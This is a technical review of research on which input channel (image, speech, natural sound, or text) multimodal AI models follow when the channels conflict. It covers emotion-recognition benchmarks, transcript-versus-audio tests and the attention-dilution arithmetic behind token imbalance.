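Piao and colleagues conclude that spoken statements generally influence models more than natural sounds do. This is clearly true of Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, and of Qwen2.5-Omni. But Gemini 3 Flash followed natural sounds more often in both comparisons, and Qwen3-Omni followed them about three times as often as speech when the image contained written words.

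The proposed explanation is that developers often start from audio encoders trained to transcribe speech, while vision encoders learn from the content of images. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it, and it doesn't explain the reversals. Perhaps a real bark stands out when the image and text are both written statements. Even then, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Omni each followed the sound about half as often as either the image or the text.

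### The order of the inputs

The condition with written words, spoken words and text compares the channels most fairly, because each channel contains a statement. In the standard order, four of the five models still followed the image most often, at rates from 44% to 75%. This suggests that the preference for images is not just a preference for photographs over words.

However, the image came first in all of those prompts. Piao and colleagues tried the other orders on two models, and for Gemma 4, changing the order could reverse the result. When the order was image, text, sound, Gemma 4 followed the image on 77.0% of the all-statement items and the text on 3.8%. When the order was text, image, sound, it followed the image on 17.1% and the text on 62.0%. Order mattered far less with photographs and natural sounds, where Gemma 4 followed the image on 60% to 68% of items in every order.

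Qwen2.5-Omni instead tended to favour whatever came just before the question. On all-statement items, it followed the image 44.0% of the time when the image came last and 12.2% when it came first. It followed the sound 16.0% of the time when the sound came last and 4.5% when it came first.

Averaged over the six orders, both models still followed the image more than either other channel in all four conditions, so the preference for images doesn't depend entirely on where they come in the order, at least in these two models. But when the evidence is all verbal, a result from one order can badly misstate the size of that preference. The high all-statement figures for Gemini 3 Flash (73.6%) and Qwen3-Omni (68.0%) come from the standard order only, so they are weaker evidence of a visual preference than they seem.

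### Reporting the conflict

The appropriate response in Tri-PvP is to report the conflict, but models rarely did so when the image was a photograph and the sound was natural. When all three channels contained statements instead, the share of answers that committed to no channel rose from 0.1% to 1.5% for Qwen3-Omni, from 0.7% to 11.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 2.0% to 7.2% for Gemma 4 and from 4.3% to 13.6% for MiniCPM-o. Qwen2.5-Omni had a much higher share on the statement items, at 60.1%.

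These figures overstate how often models reported a conflict, because they include refusals and requests for clarification. Gemma 4 gave few uncommitted answers about photographs and natural sounds; 95% of them were refusals, and under 3% mentioned a disagreement. On the all-statement items, 84% of Qwen2.5-Omni's uncommitted answers involved a refusal, but 76% also acknowledged the conflict. Gemini 3 Flash almost never refused on those items, and when it didn't commit to a channel, it usually listed all three.

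A neutral question, such as which animal is present, seems to call for a single answer, so a model may leave out others it has detected. Piao and colleagues leave prompts that ask for every source to future work. Their rates therefore measure how often models report a conflict unprompted, not whether they can find one when asked.

### How much of this is poor hearing?

Every model tested in MMA-Bench did worse on sound questions than on picture questions, even when the sound and picture matched. Chen and colleagues suspect that the drop in performance on swapped clips comes from weak audio representations "rather than a preference for visual information". Their test with black frames and the original sound provides a rough check of this explanation.

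Qwen3-Omni identified 57.4% of the sounds on matched clips, 44.7% with black frames, and 14.6% on swapped clips. Losing the helpful picture therefore accounts for about 13 points of the fall, and adding a conflicting one accounts for about 30. Poor sound recognition can't explain the second drop, but it is still a serious limit. Even if Qwen3-Omni could ignore the picture completely, it would presumably get more than half of the swapped clips wrong.

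For Qwen2.5-Omni, which scored 33.7% with black frames, the same calculation attributes 13 points of the drop to losing the picture and 9 to the conflict. However, the black-frame score may understate how well the model recognises sounds. When asked about the visual content of the black video, it named the original class 45.3% of the time, which it could only have done from the sound. The soundtrack and target class were the same for both questions, so the model must recognise some sounds that it doesn't name when asked about the audio. If 45.3% is closer to its true ability, the conflict accounts for about 20 of the 21 points it lost.

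Tri-PvP also includes spoken statements, and a clear voice naming an animal should be much easier to recognise than a natural sound. Yet when the image was a photograph, Gemini 3 Flash followed the voice on only 2.0% of items and Qwen3-Omni on 5.4%. A failure to recognise the audio is unlikely to explain rates that low. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) gives a more direct example, in which two retrained versions of a model described the violin melody in an ensemble recording but still answered from the image.

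A model can also follow the picture both because it recognizes sounds poorly and because it favors the picture. If it can barely identify a sound, giving that sound less weight could justify some of its choices in the neutral tests, but not a wrong answer to a question about the sound.

### Newer models

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on MMA-Bench's swapped clips than the two Gemini 2.0 models, although all three scored between 57% and 60% on sound in matched clips. Newer or larger models may be better at using only the channel the question asks about. But the even newer Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro still strongly preferred images in the neutral three-way test.

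The most recent models in these studies are Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 E4B and MiniCPM-o 4.5. None of the three studies tested an OpenAI model or any model released since mid-2026. Only MMA-Bench used video, and its newest models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni, are from 2025. The evidence that models follow video when asked about the sound therefore comes from older models than the evidence that they follow still images over sound.

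## Do models also follow the picture when judging emotion and speech?

Models do not always follow the picture. When a speaker's face and voice suggest different feelings, several models follow the voice. When written words contradict a recording, models often follow the words, even when told to trust the recording. Speech complicates these tests because it carries both words and a tone of voice, so a model that favours the "audio" could be relying on either.

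### Film clips with conflicting emotions

The main evidence that models favour the voice comes from CA-MER, a test set of 1,500 film and television clips described in *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The "true" emotion matches only the face in 500 clips, only the voice in another 500, and both in the remaining 500. In one clip where face and voice conflict, a man's wife has amnesia and no longer recognises him. He speaks calmly, but his face shows sorrow.

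To label the clips, GPT-4o described the face from up to eight frames, and an audio version of GPT-4o described the voice. GPT-4o then reduced each description to one of nine emotions. Emotion-LLaMA, an open model specialised in emotion, supplied a third label from all the inputs together. Three people checked the labels. The designers treated the label with two votes out of three as the true emotion and discarded clips with three different labels.

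The tested models explain in their own words what the person feels, and ChatGPT extracts the emotions they name. Accuracy here means the share of named emotions that are correct, and recall means the share of correct emotions that the model names. If the correct answer is "sad" and the model answers "sad and calm", its accuracy is 50% and its recall is 100%.

| Model | Inputs besides text | Accuracy, face right | Accuracy, voice right | Recall, face right | Recall, voice right |
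|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion-LLaMA | Video and sound | 47.66% | 59.94% | 51.45% | 51.63% |
| VITA-1.5 | Video and sound | 49.36% | 57.51% | 46.60% | 48.15% |
| SALMONN | Sound | 29.37% | 53.35% | 22.56% | 34.19% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | Video | 40.71% | 41.08% | 42.01% | 41.01% |
| Chat-UniVi | Video | 43.43% | 42.28% | 42.42% | 36.31% |

Emotion-LLaMA's accuracy was 12 points lower when only the face conveyed the correct emotion than when only the voice did. The gap was twice as large for SALMONN, which has no access to the face. Emotion-LLaMA's accuracy was 59.23% when face and voice agreed, so a misleading voice lowered it by about 12 points, while a misleading face didn't lower it. Han and colleagues attribute this mainly to the much larger number of video tokens.

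Emotion-LLaMA had similar recall in both kinds of conflict, naming the true emotion about equally often, but it added more wrong emotions when the face showed the true one. Perhaps it often reported the voice's emotion alongside the face's. If so, the bias is weaker than the accuracy figures suggest, because the model still recognized the face's emotion.

### How good are the labels?

The face and voice labels differ in every conflict clip, so the third label determines which one counts as correct. That label came from a version of Emotion-LLaMA trained to classify emotions, and another version of the same model was then tested. This overlap probably raises Emotion-LLaMA's scores overall, and it could also widen the gap. If the classifier favors voices, it will mark the voice as correct in some clips where a careful viewer would judge the face to be right. Any model that also favors voices,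 including VITA-1.5, will be marked correct on those clips.

The three checkers should have caught the clearest mistakes, but they may have accepted the proposed label in ambiguous cases. A separate exercise gives some support for the gap. Three people rated Emotion-LLaMA's explanations without knowing which model had written them, and the average score was 5.65 out of 10 when the face was right and 6.39 when the voice was right.

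It is also unclear whether each clip has one true emotion. Wang and Zhou (2026) point out in *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict* that channels can conflict because of mixed emotions, a personal style of expression or the context, without anyone hiding a feeling. In one CA-MER clip, the face moves from worry or surprise to happiness, the voice sounds doubtful, and the subtitle reads "It's not working, is it". The clip is labelled "happy", but the character may have felt doubt and then relief.

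### Is it the tone or the words?

CA-MER's voice labels don't isolate tone. The audio version of GPT-4o was asked about tone, speed and other vocal characteristics, but its description of one angry speaker also mentions her "choice of words". In that clip, and in the one with the doubtful voice, the subtitles fit the voice better than the face. Such a match is probably common, since actors usually deliver a line in a tone that suits it. When the words match the voice, a model that follows the words will seem to follow the voice.

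mPLUG-Owl3 and Chat-UniVi had no access to the sound, yet they were about as accurate when the correct answer matched the voice as when it matched the face. They most likely got the missing information from subtitles, either in their text input or on the screen. One of GPT-4o's descriptions of a face mentions the subtitles.

Tone does seem to contribute to judgments of emotion. *DualAffect* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that receives some sound features merged with the picture and others as separate tokens. When the separate tokens were blanked, the model's average score on CA-MER fell by 2.66 points, with the largest fall on clips where the voice conveyed the correct emotion. Properly isolating tone requires keeping the words the same while the voice and face change, as *When Audio and Video Mislead* (2026) does by fixing the transcript for each line of dialogue.

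Favouring the sound may be reasonable. The clips come from the MER2023 collection, on which a speech encoder alone reached an F1 score of 0.85 and a video encoder alone reached 0.61. Under the weighting rule for combining cues, a model should rely more on the sound in such material. CA-MER has as many clips where the face is right as clips where the voice is right, which may not be the proportion in ordinary films. Its results are therefore evidence that the models are biased towards sound, but they don't establish that the models rely on it too much.

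### A study that points towards the face

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) reached an apparently opposite result in *Physics-based phenomenological characterization of cross-modal bias in multimodal models*. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 3n, a small Google model, on CREMA-D, a collection of 7,442 clips of actors performing six emotions. The models judged each clip with both face and voice, with a silent soundtrack, and with blank frames.

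Both models answered "neutral" too often. Their errors with face and voice together were much more like their errors with the face alone than with the voice alone. For example, Gemma 3n answered "neutral" for most of the voices it misjudged, but this tendency almost disappeared when it was also given the face. Kim, Kang and colleagues conclude that adding a channel can strengthen another channel's dominance instead of correcting it.

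However, these were ordinary clips, with the same intended emotion in face and voice. Similar errors could mean that the models ignored the voice, or that the voice added little information to the face. Even people find the voices in CREMA-D hard to judge. They named the intended emotion from the sound alone 40.9% of the time, according to *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*. The words help little too, because actors spoke one of 12 set sentences in each clip, in one of the six emotions, as *Speech emotion recognition using machine learning techniques* explains. Relying on the face may be sensible for such clips.

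### Can the two results be reconciled?

The two studies used different models, but that can't fully explain their results. In *AV-EMO-Reasoning*, Zhou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Omni on real conflicts, pairing the sound from one recording with the picture from another recording of the same speaker expressing the opposite emotion. The model mostly followed the voice. Its answer matched the voice in 64% of these clips and the face in 11%. The figures were 76% and 2% for MiniCPM-o 2.6, and 67% and 3% for Baichuan-Omni-1.5.

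Zhou and colleagues consider this a preference for the weaker channel, because all three models scored higher with video alone than with sound alone. Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, scored 79% with video and 55% with sound. But with both channels present, the models got 72% to 77% of answers right while their average F1 score across the four emotions was only 0.29 to 0.36, so most of the clips probably share one label. A model that defaults to the most common label when the sound is only noise could score well on the video-only test without using the face. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the face was more informative than the sound.

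The voice in those swapped clips also came with its own words. *EmoMM* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of the voice from that of the words. Its 4,000 Chinese and English clips have separate labels for the transcript, the sound and the video, each from people who had access to only that channel. In clips where exactly one channel contradicted the overall emotion, models did best when the transcript was one of the two that matched it, next best when the sound was, and worst when the video was. The transcript labels also agreed best with the overall labels, so this order is partly justified.

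Sun, Zhang and colleagues also measured how much accuracy each channel adds, averaged over the combinations of other channels it can be added to. Video provided 33.3% of the total when the channels agreed and 20.8% when they conflicted. This calculation can't completely separate tone from words, because a recording of someone's voice also contains the words they say.

Models may take the emotion from the words when the words convey it, and from the face when they don't. This tentative explanation would account for most of these results, including the voice's advantage in CA-MER, where the words usually fit the voice, and the face's apparent influence in CREMA-D, where the words are uninformative. It also fits earlier research in which audio models tended to answer "neutral" when the words gave no clue, as summarised by Jing and Laban (2026) in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal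 Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*.

One result from Zhou and colleagues doesn't fit well. They also made artificial clips by having a speech generator read the same script in two opposite emotions and animating a face to match each reading. They then combined the voice from one version with the face from the other, so the words were the same for both. Qwen2.5-Omni's answers still matched the voice in 60% to 63% of cases and the face in 11% to 14%. Tone must have had some influence, unless the scripts happened to favour the voice's emotion. However, the animated faces may have been hard to read. The published rates for these clips also don't add up to 100%, so they are best treated as approximate.

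### When a transcript contradicts the recording

When a model judges what someone says rather than how they feel, the closest equivalent would be a mismatch between lip movements and sound, as in McGurk and MacDonald's experiment. *Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise* (2026) applies that test to AV-HuBERT, a speech recogniser rather than a language model, and notes that little research has compared multimodal models with people in this way. The evidence on conflicts between speech and written text is much better.

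Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, created 57,602 such conflicts in eight languages. Each one, in a set called ALME, pairs a short recording of natural speech with a transcript that has one thing changed, such as "three cats" to "five cats" or "is open" to "is not open". The model then answers a question with two options, one matching the recording and the other matching the transcript. The prompt warns that the transcript may be incorrect and tells the model to answer from what it hears. The main measure is the text dominance ratio:

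$$\text{TDR} = \frac{n_{\text{text}}}{n_{\text{text}} + n_{\text{audio}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{text}}$ and $n_{\text{audio}}$ are the numbers of answers that followed the transcript and the recording.

| Model | Correct with sound alone | Followed the text, all languages | Followed the text, English | Followed the text, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 16.6% | 8.1% | 31.8% |
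| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 23.2% | 11.3% | 42.8% |
| Ultravox | 82.2% | 48.8% | 39.2% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 56.2% |

To check whether the models were simply bad at following the instruction, Billa replaced the recording with a transcript from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The models now had two conflicting texts, with the same indications of which to trust. Gemini followed the wrong text only 1.6% of the time and GPT-4o 0.9%. The Whisper test left out clips where Whisper got the key word wrong, and those might have been the hardest to hear. But even if Gemini had followed the text on all of those clips in the test with recordings, its rate on the other clips in that test would still have been about 11%.

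Mishearing explains some of the remaining gap, since a model that can't make out a word has good reason to use the transcript, even one that may contain errors. With two options, a model that guesses when it hasn't heard the answer will be right half the time, so Gemini's 2.8% error rate with sound alone suggests that it missed the answer in about 5.6% of clips. Even if it followed the text in all of those, another 11 points would remain unexplained. The same rough calculation leaves about 9 points of GPT-4o's 23.2% and 19 of Qwen2-Audio's 63.2%. Much of the difference between models may therefore come from how well they hear, but all four still prefer the text.

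Yan and colleagues' neutral test is consistent with this, since all ten models favored the text over the sound. However, the models tested in ALME are several generations old, so its exact rates may not apply to current systems.

### Why transcribing first made it worse

Billa tested Gemini on 14,369 English and Japanese conflicts between speech and a supplied transcript. Gemini followed the transcript 19.0% of the time, and asking it to write down the spoken words first raised the rate to 33.0%, which suggests that the problem wasn't extracting the words from the sound. Telling it to ignore the transcript completely lowered the rate to 7.9%, and telling it that someone had deliberately corrupted the transcript lowered it to 3.8%.

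Billa explains these results with "arbitration accessibility", his term for whether a model can use the information it has in a comparison. Gemini can answer from the spoken words when nothing contradicts them, so it has that information. But when the supplied transcript differs from the speech, Gemini can't weigh the two against each other as easily as it can weigh two texts. On this account, an instruction to transcribe pushes the model further towards the text it already relies on.

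Oddly, having Gemini transcribe the speech first made things worse, although Whisper's transcript had nearly eliminated the problem. Gemini may have copied from the altered transcript it was given, whereas Whisper was not given that transcript. The transcribe-first prompt also lacked the extra warning that the transcript may be incorrect. The standard output format had no place for a transcription before the answer, so if that format applied here too, Gemini may never have written one. Comparing any transcriptions it produced with the recordings would help to explain the result.

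The 3.8% result is also ambiguous. In these tests the transcript always points to the wrong answer, so a model that relies on the warning can choose the other option without using the audio.

The same problem affects a training experiment that Billa cites as support. Training Ultravox's language model on a mix of conflicting and matching clips reduced how often it followed the text from 49.4% to 25.5% on kinds of conflict that weren't in the training data. Training only the audio adapter raised the rate to 75.9%. Billa takes these results as a sign that the tendency to follow the text comes from how the language model handles conflicts, not from the audio input.

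But accuracy with sound alone fell from 80.1% to 56.3% after the first kind of training and to 53.8% after the second, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The model with the retrained adapter may have followed the text because it could no longer get much information from the sound. The other model may have learned to reject the transcript whenever the prompt contained a warning and accept it otherwise. If training used the same prompts as the tests, this shortcut would give good scores on both conflicting and matching clips without using the sound at all. It is still plausible that a model can have information without being able to compare it, but the gap between Gemini's results with sound and with text is much better evidence for this than the training experiment.

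### Tone of voice in conversation

ALME changes the facts a speaker states, so it doesn't test tone. Tone can contradict words even when the transcript is perfect. In an example from *When Tone and Words Disagree* (2026), a soldier facing death expresses love in a frightened voice. Jing and Laban cite experiments showing that people often give tone more weight than words in such cases.

In *When Text Misleads*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 501 multiple-choice questions about 117 recorded conversations. The questions ask about things like a speaker's emotion, intention or attitude. In 333 of them, the transcript suggests a plausible wrong answer, but the way people speak supports a different one. In the other 168, both support the same answer.

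The five main models that read only the transcript scored 91.7% to 98.2% on the second group. As expected, they scored only 33.0% to 47.7% on the conflict questions, which the designers chose because the transcript would be misleading. Hearing the conversation hardly helped. Eight audio models scored 33.6% to 46.8% on the conflict questions and chose the answer suggested by the transcript 29.7% to 39.9% of the time.

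Six of the models took the test both with and without sound. With sound, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on conflict questions rose from 41.1% to 44.7%, a difference well within the margin of error, while its accuracy on the other questions fell from 92.9% to 83.9%. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy fell from 42.9% to 40.5% on the conflict questions and from 91.1% to 83.3% on the others. The sound did change the models' answers, but it often made them less accurate.

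Some of the low scores may come from problems with the questions. The designers proposed the correct answers based on the speakers' instructions on how to behave, but a speaker told to be frustrated doesn't necessarily sound frustrated. To check for this, seven reviewers listened to the audio for 350 of the 501 questions, including 230 of the conflict questions.

Jing and Laban looked for the same difficulty in existing recordings, without writing questions to bring it out. They scored the words and voice of each utterance for pleasantness, energy and sense of control, and measured the distance between the two sets of scores. When the model could hear the recording, its odds of error rose with this distance in acted, conversational and spontaneous speech. Simpler classifiers trained on the same measurements didn't make more errors on the acted speech as the distance grew, so the mismatch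 doesn't make the emotion impossible to recover. The results don't show whether the models followed the words or the voice when the two disagreed.

Sarcasm tests whether models use tone, and here too they depend heavily on the words. On *MuSaG* (2025), a German test set, the best text-only model reached an F1 score of 83% from the transcript. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 67% from the sound alone and 61% from the video alone. Only Qwen2.5-Omni did better with the sound than with the transcript. *CLASH* (2026) compares recordings altered to keep either the words or the prosody (the pitch, rhythm and stress of speech). Qwen3-Omni distinguished sarcastic from sincere remarks better from the words than from the prosody. Its score was 0.14 higher on one collection and 0.30 higher on another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

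Models use prosody to some extent, but they may use it badly. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Hear What They Expect* that adding sound made Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni call more sincere remarks sarcastic, but didn't help them detect more of the sarcastic ones. The errors were concentrated in speech with raised pitch and irregular pauses, which don't mark sarcasm in the Mandarin and English recordings. Gemini 3 Flash Preview showed the same effect.

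## Does the number of tokens decide which channel wins?

Emotion-LLaMA tends to follow the voice when face and voice disagree, and Han and colleagues attribute this mainly to the number of tokens in each channel. The model receives 256 tokens from the video and one from the sound. Other models also receive more tokens from video than from sound, but the imbalance is smaller.

| Model | Video tokens | Sound tokens | Video tokens per sound token |
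|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion-LLaMA | 256 | 1 | 256 |
| M2-Omni | 6,144 | 256 | 24 |
| VITA-1.5, eight-second clip | 2,048 | 93 | 22 |

A typical model processes hundreds of video tokens per second but far fewer sound tokens, because encoders split every frame into many patches, while one vector can cover a relatively long stretch of sound. *Keep What Audio Cannot Say* (2026) gives an example with as few as two sound tokens per second. *Deferred Audio Pruning with Local Audio-Visual Dynamics for Omni-LLMs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports about 25 per second for Qwen2.5-Omni.

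This imbalance could favour either channel. If every token attracts some attention, the picture should collect more in total because it has more tokens. But attention might also spread so thinly over hundreds of similar patches that the sound's few information-rich tokens stand out. Han and colleagues hold this second view, usually called dilution. They argue that video information is sparse and noisy, so models come to favour compact cues from the sound.

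### Measuring attention

Han and colleagues measure the attention share, which they call the unimodal attention proportion, at the moment the model produces the first word that names an emotion. For the sound in one layer, it is

$$\text{UAP}_A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{a \in A}\omega_h(a)$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads, $A$ is the set of sound tokens, and $\omega_h(a)$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $a$. In Emotion-LLaMA's middle layers, the single sound token had a larger share than all 256 video tokens together. Its weight was above 0.15, while the largest weight on any video token was about 0.001.

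These measurements come from clips where the face showed the true emotion and the model misidentified it. Han and colleagues don't give the same figures for clips that the model got right. The sound token may receive just as much attention in those clips, in which case the attention wouldn't explain the errors.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, use two other measures, which compare text with a second channel such as images or sound. Let $A_T$ be the total attention weight on the text tokens while the model writes its answer, and $A_O$ the total on the other channel's tokens. Let $|T|$ and $|O|$ be the numbers of tokens. The Modality Dominance Index is the ratio of attention per token:

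$$\text{MDI} = \frac{A_T/|T|}{A_O/|O|}$$

An MDI of 3 means that the average text token gets three times as much attention as the average token of the other channel. The Attention Efficiency Index divides the text's share of the attention by its share of the tokens:

$$\text{AEI} = \frac{A_T/(A_T+A_O)}{|T|/(|T|+|O|)}$$

If text makes up 10% of the tokens and gets 40% of the attention, the AEI is 4. For a single input, the AEI can be calculated from the MDI and the token counts, so the two indices are not independent evidence. Both formulas also work for comparing sound with video.

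Text can receive less than half of the attention even when the MDI is high. In the last two layers of VideoLLaMA3, a model that takes video and text, the average text token received about 158 times as much attention as the average video token. But the input had only about 15 text tokens and more than 2,300 video tokens, so the video received 51% of the attention.

### The arithmetic for one head

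The softmax determines what happens to a channel's share when the number of its tokens changes. Suppose one head gives each of $n$ sound tokens a weight $a$ and each of $m$ video tokens a weight $v$. Of the attention that goes to these two channels, the sound's share is

$$\frac{na}{na+mv}$$

Each weight is an exponential of the token's score divided by the same sum, so the sum cancels when one weight is divided by another:

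$$\frac{a}{v} = e^{s_A - s_V}$$

The ratio $a/v$ depends only on the scores $s_A$ and $s_V$ of the sound and video tokens. If each sound token appears $k$ times in the sequence and the scores stay the same, the sound tokens' share rises to $kna/(kna+mv)$, but $a/v$ doesn't change.

Han and colleagues' figures for Emotion-LLaMA give a rough example. With one sound token, 256 video tokens and $a = 150v$, the sound's share of attention is 150/406, or 37%. With 256 copies of the sound token, it rises to 38,400/38,656, or 99%. The ratio of 150 is an underestimate because it is based on the largest weight observed for any video token. Han and colleagues found that the one sound token received more attention than all 256 video tokens combined, so its weight must be more than 256 times the average video token's.

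Extra tokens dilute attention to every token in the sequence. If the number of video tokens in a clip doubles, the larger sum in the softmax lowers the weight of each sound token and each original video token by the same factor, and the sound's share of attention falls. With fixed scores, adding tokens to a channel can only raise its share in a head, so dilution can't favour the channel with fewer tokens unless the scores change too.

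In one head, having $k$ copies of a channel's tokens changes its share of attention as much as adding $\ln k$ to the original tokens' scores. For 256 copies, that is about 5.5. *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports that models became better at detecting conflicts after the researchers made this kind of change, adding a small constant to the scores of whichever part of the input contributed less to the attention step's output. The imbalance was already in the scores, and the softmax didn't remove it.

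### Copying the sound token and retraining

Han and colleagues trained a series of models based on Emotion-LLaMA, each with 1, 50, 100, 200 or 256 copies of the sound token. The copies were identical, so the extra ones added no information about the voice. Going by the arithmetic for one attention head, the model with 256 copies should have depended almost entirely on the voice.

Instead, as the number of copies grew, the models got better at clips where the face showed the true emotion and worse at clips where the voice did. With 256 tokens for each channel, they did better on the face clips than on the voice clips, reversing the earlier bias. Accuracy on clips where face and voice agreed hardly changed.

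The most likely reason for the mismatch is that each model learned its own scores. A model that trains with 256 copies of the sound token can learn to give each copy a much lower score. Lowering the scores by 5.5 would return the voice to its original share, and lowering them further would reduce it below that. It is unclear why training would go that far. Perhaps a long run of identical vectors is so little use to a language model that it learns to ignore the whole run.

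Training could also have changed how the models use the face. In the original model, one token summarises the whole voice, which makes the voice easy to learn from. Copying that token to 256 positions may remove this advantage, so that the model learns more from the video tokens. The copies also change the distances between the video, the sound and the question, which can affect attention scores.

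Even the attention weights in the original model are hard to interpret. If the sound token follows the video tokens, as Han and colleagues' notation suggests, it can take in information from them in the early layers. By the middle layers its vector may contain information about the face as well as the voice, in which case a large weight on that token would not measure attention to sound alone.

Han and colleagues report the retrained models' accuracy but not their attention weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the voice's attention share went up or down. A useful follow-up would be to copy the sound token in the original Emotion-LLaMA without retraining it. If that model then relied more on the voice, the reversal would have to come from training. The result is still good evidence that the number of tokens a model trains with can affect which channel it follows, since the gap narrowed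 steadily as the number of copies increased. But it comes from one model design and one kind of task.

### Copying tokens without retraining

Wu and colleagues copied tokens in trained models without changing the prompt's text. For sound, they tested Qwen2-Audio on recordings of emotional speech. They also tested models for time series (such as sensor readings) and graphs (networks of linked items). The table gives the MDI in the last two layers.

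| Model and channel | Original tokens | 5 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, sound | 1.16 | 6.73 | 8.70 |
| ChatTS, time series | 3.52 | 9.28 | 16.25 |
| GraphGPT, graphs | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.35 |

In Qwen2-Audio, the average text token went from receiving slightly more attention than a sound token to receiving almost nine times as much. Wu and colleagues take this as support for dilution. But by the arithmetic for one head, these figures should not change, because copying a token leaves the ratio between weights the same.

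Part of the explanation must be that the scores change from layer to layer. The copies attend to each other and the text attends to the copies, so after the first layer the vectors differ from those in the original run. The copies also occupy new positions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that repetition may affect how the model encodes position and rescales its vectors between layers.

Another part may come from averaging over heads, which can raise the MDI even when no score changes. Suppose an input has one text token and one sound token. The first head gives 0.1 of its attention to the text and 0.9 to the sound, and the second gives 0.9 to the text and 0.1 to the sound. Both tokens average 0.5, so the MDI is 1. If the input has ten copies of the sound token instead, the first head gives 0.01 to the text and 0.10 to each copy, and the second gives 0.47 to the text and 0.05 to each copy.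 The text token now averages 0.24 and each copy 0.076, so the MDI is 3.2. It has risen even though the ratio of the text token's attention to each sound token's is the same as before in both heads, and the sound's total share has grown from 50% to 76%.

Qwen2-Audio's total attention seems to have moved in the same direction. In its middle layers, the text originally received 73% of the attention and the sound 27%. The published AEI values and token counts imply that the sound's share rose to about 46% with five copies and 70% with ten, even as the MDI in those layers rose from 3.24 to 10.10. The growing text dominance that Wu and colleagues describe is growth in attention per token, not in the text's share of total attention.

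That doesn't show whether the model relied more on the recording. Wu and colleagues report attention but not accuracy for the copied inputs, and none of the tests included both sound and video. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which of the two would win a conflict.

### Exceptions in the same data

Graphs are the exception to text dominance in Wu and colleagues' results. GraphGPT received about 25 graph tokens and 597 text tokens on average, and each graph token got about five times as much attention as a text token. They attribute this to graph tokens being compact and rich in information, so attention to them isn't diluted. Copying the graph tokens ten times raised the MDI above 1, which fits that explanation.

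The time-series results fit less well. ChatTS also received more text tokens (about 67) than time-series tokens (about 33), so dilution should have favoured the time series. Instead, each text token got 3.5 times as much attention as each time-series token in the last layers. Wu and colleagues suggest that the wording of the task also matters, because these prompts contain facts needed to interpret the numbers. That may be right, but it means token counts alone don't predict even the attention per token.

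The MDI also doesn't indicate how much a model uses a channel. Wu and colleagues sorted questions for LLaVA-1.5, a model for images and text, into five groups by their MDI. Removing the image lowered accuracy from 30% to 10% in the group with the highest MDI and raised it from 15% to 20% in the group with the lowest. The 20-point loss suggests that a model can depend on an image whose tokens each get little attention. Wu and colleagues conclude instead that the model neglects images where they matter most, but then removing the image wouldn't have lowered accuracy so much. The groups seem to have been small, since the accuracies are all multiples of 5%.

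### Removing tokens

If a large number of tokens weakens a channel, removing some of them should strengthen it. Wu and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-1.5 on MMMU-Pro, a test of difficult questions about images. They removed 90% of the image tokens, either choosing them at random or keeping the 10% that received the most attention in the vision encoder.

| Image tokens | MDI, last layers | Accuracy |
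|---|---|---|
| All | 15.63 | 33.23% |
| 10%, chosen by the encoder's attention | 3.46 | 33.70% |
| 10%, chosen at random | 3.49 | 30.29% |

Both methods lowered the MDI by the same amount, but accuracy fell by 3 points when the patches to keep were chosen at random and hardly changed when the choice was informed. Accuracy therefore depended on whether the useful patches were kept, and the balance of attention per token made little difference by itself.

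MMMU-Pro isn't ideal for testing this, because the model gets two thirds of the questions wrong even with all the image tokens. On 500 questions from MMBench, an easier test, it scored 73.4% with all the tokens and 72.6% with an informed selection of 10% of them. Most of the image tokens were evidently redundant for these questions, but removing them didn't make the model use the image better.

Keeping only the video tokens that received the most attention improved accuracy modestly. Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL, a model without sound input, answer 2,000 questions from a video test called MVBench. Its accuracy was 61% with all the video tokens, 64% with the half that received the most attention, and 58% with a random half. Both halves had a much lower MDI than the full video, but only the most-attended half improved accuracy, so here too the choice of tokens mattered more than their number.

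Lee and colleagues did similar work on Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes in sound and video. They wanted to make the model faster by removing tokens, so they measured what each channel's tokens contribute. They replaced the tokens of one video frame, or the sound tokens for the same stretch of time, with their average. Then they measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed, and divided by the number of tokens replaced. Per token, sound had 9.8 times as much effect as video.

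This large difference per token doesn't make sound the stronger channel. Neighbouring frames show much the same thing, so the model loses little when one is removed, even if it depends heavily on the video as a whole. Lee and colleagues found such redundancy when they measured effective rank, an estimate of how many independent directions a channel's vectors span, which was 1.7 times higher for sound than for video. And in a model like VITA-1.5, where video has over 20 times as many tokens as sound, video would still have about twice the total effect if each sound token had 9.8 times the effect of a video token and the effects simply added up.

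Lee and colleagues also fixed the total number of tokens and varied the proportion of sound tokens they kept. Raising that proportion from 20% to 80%, while keeping fewer video tokens, improved accuracy by about 10% in relative terms on AVUT, a test centred on sound, and by about 8% on WorldSense, where most questions are about the picture. On AVUT, the gain came from questions about sound, while accuracy on questions about the picture barely changed.

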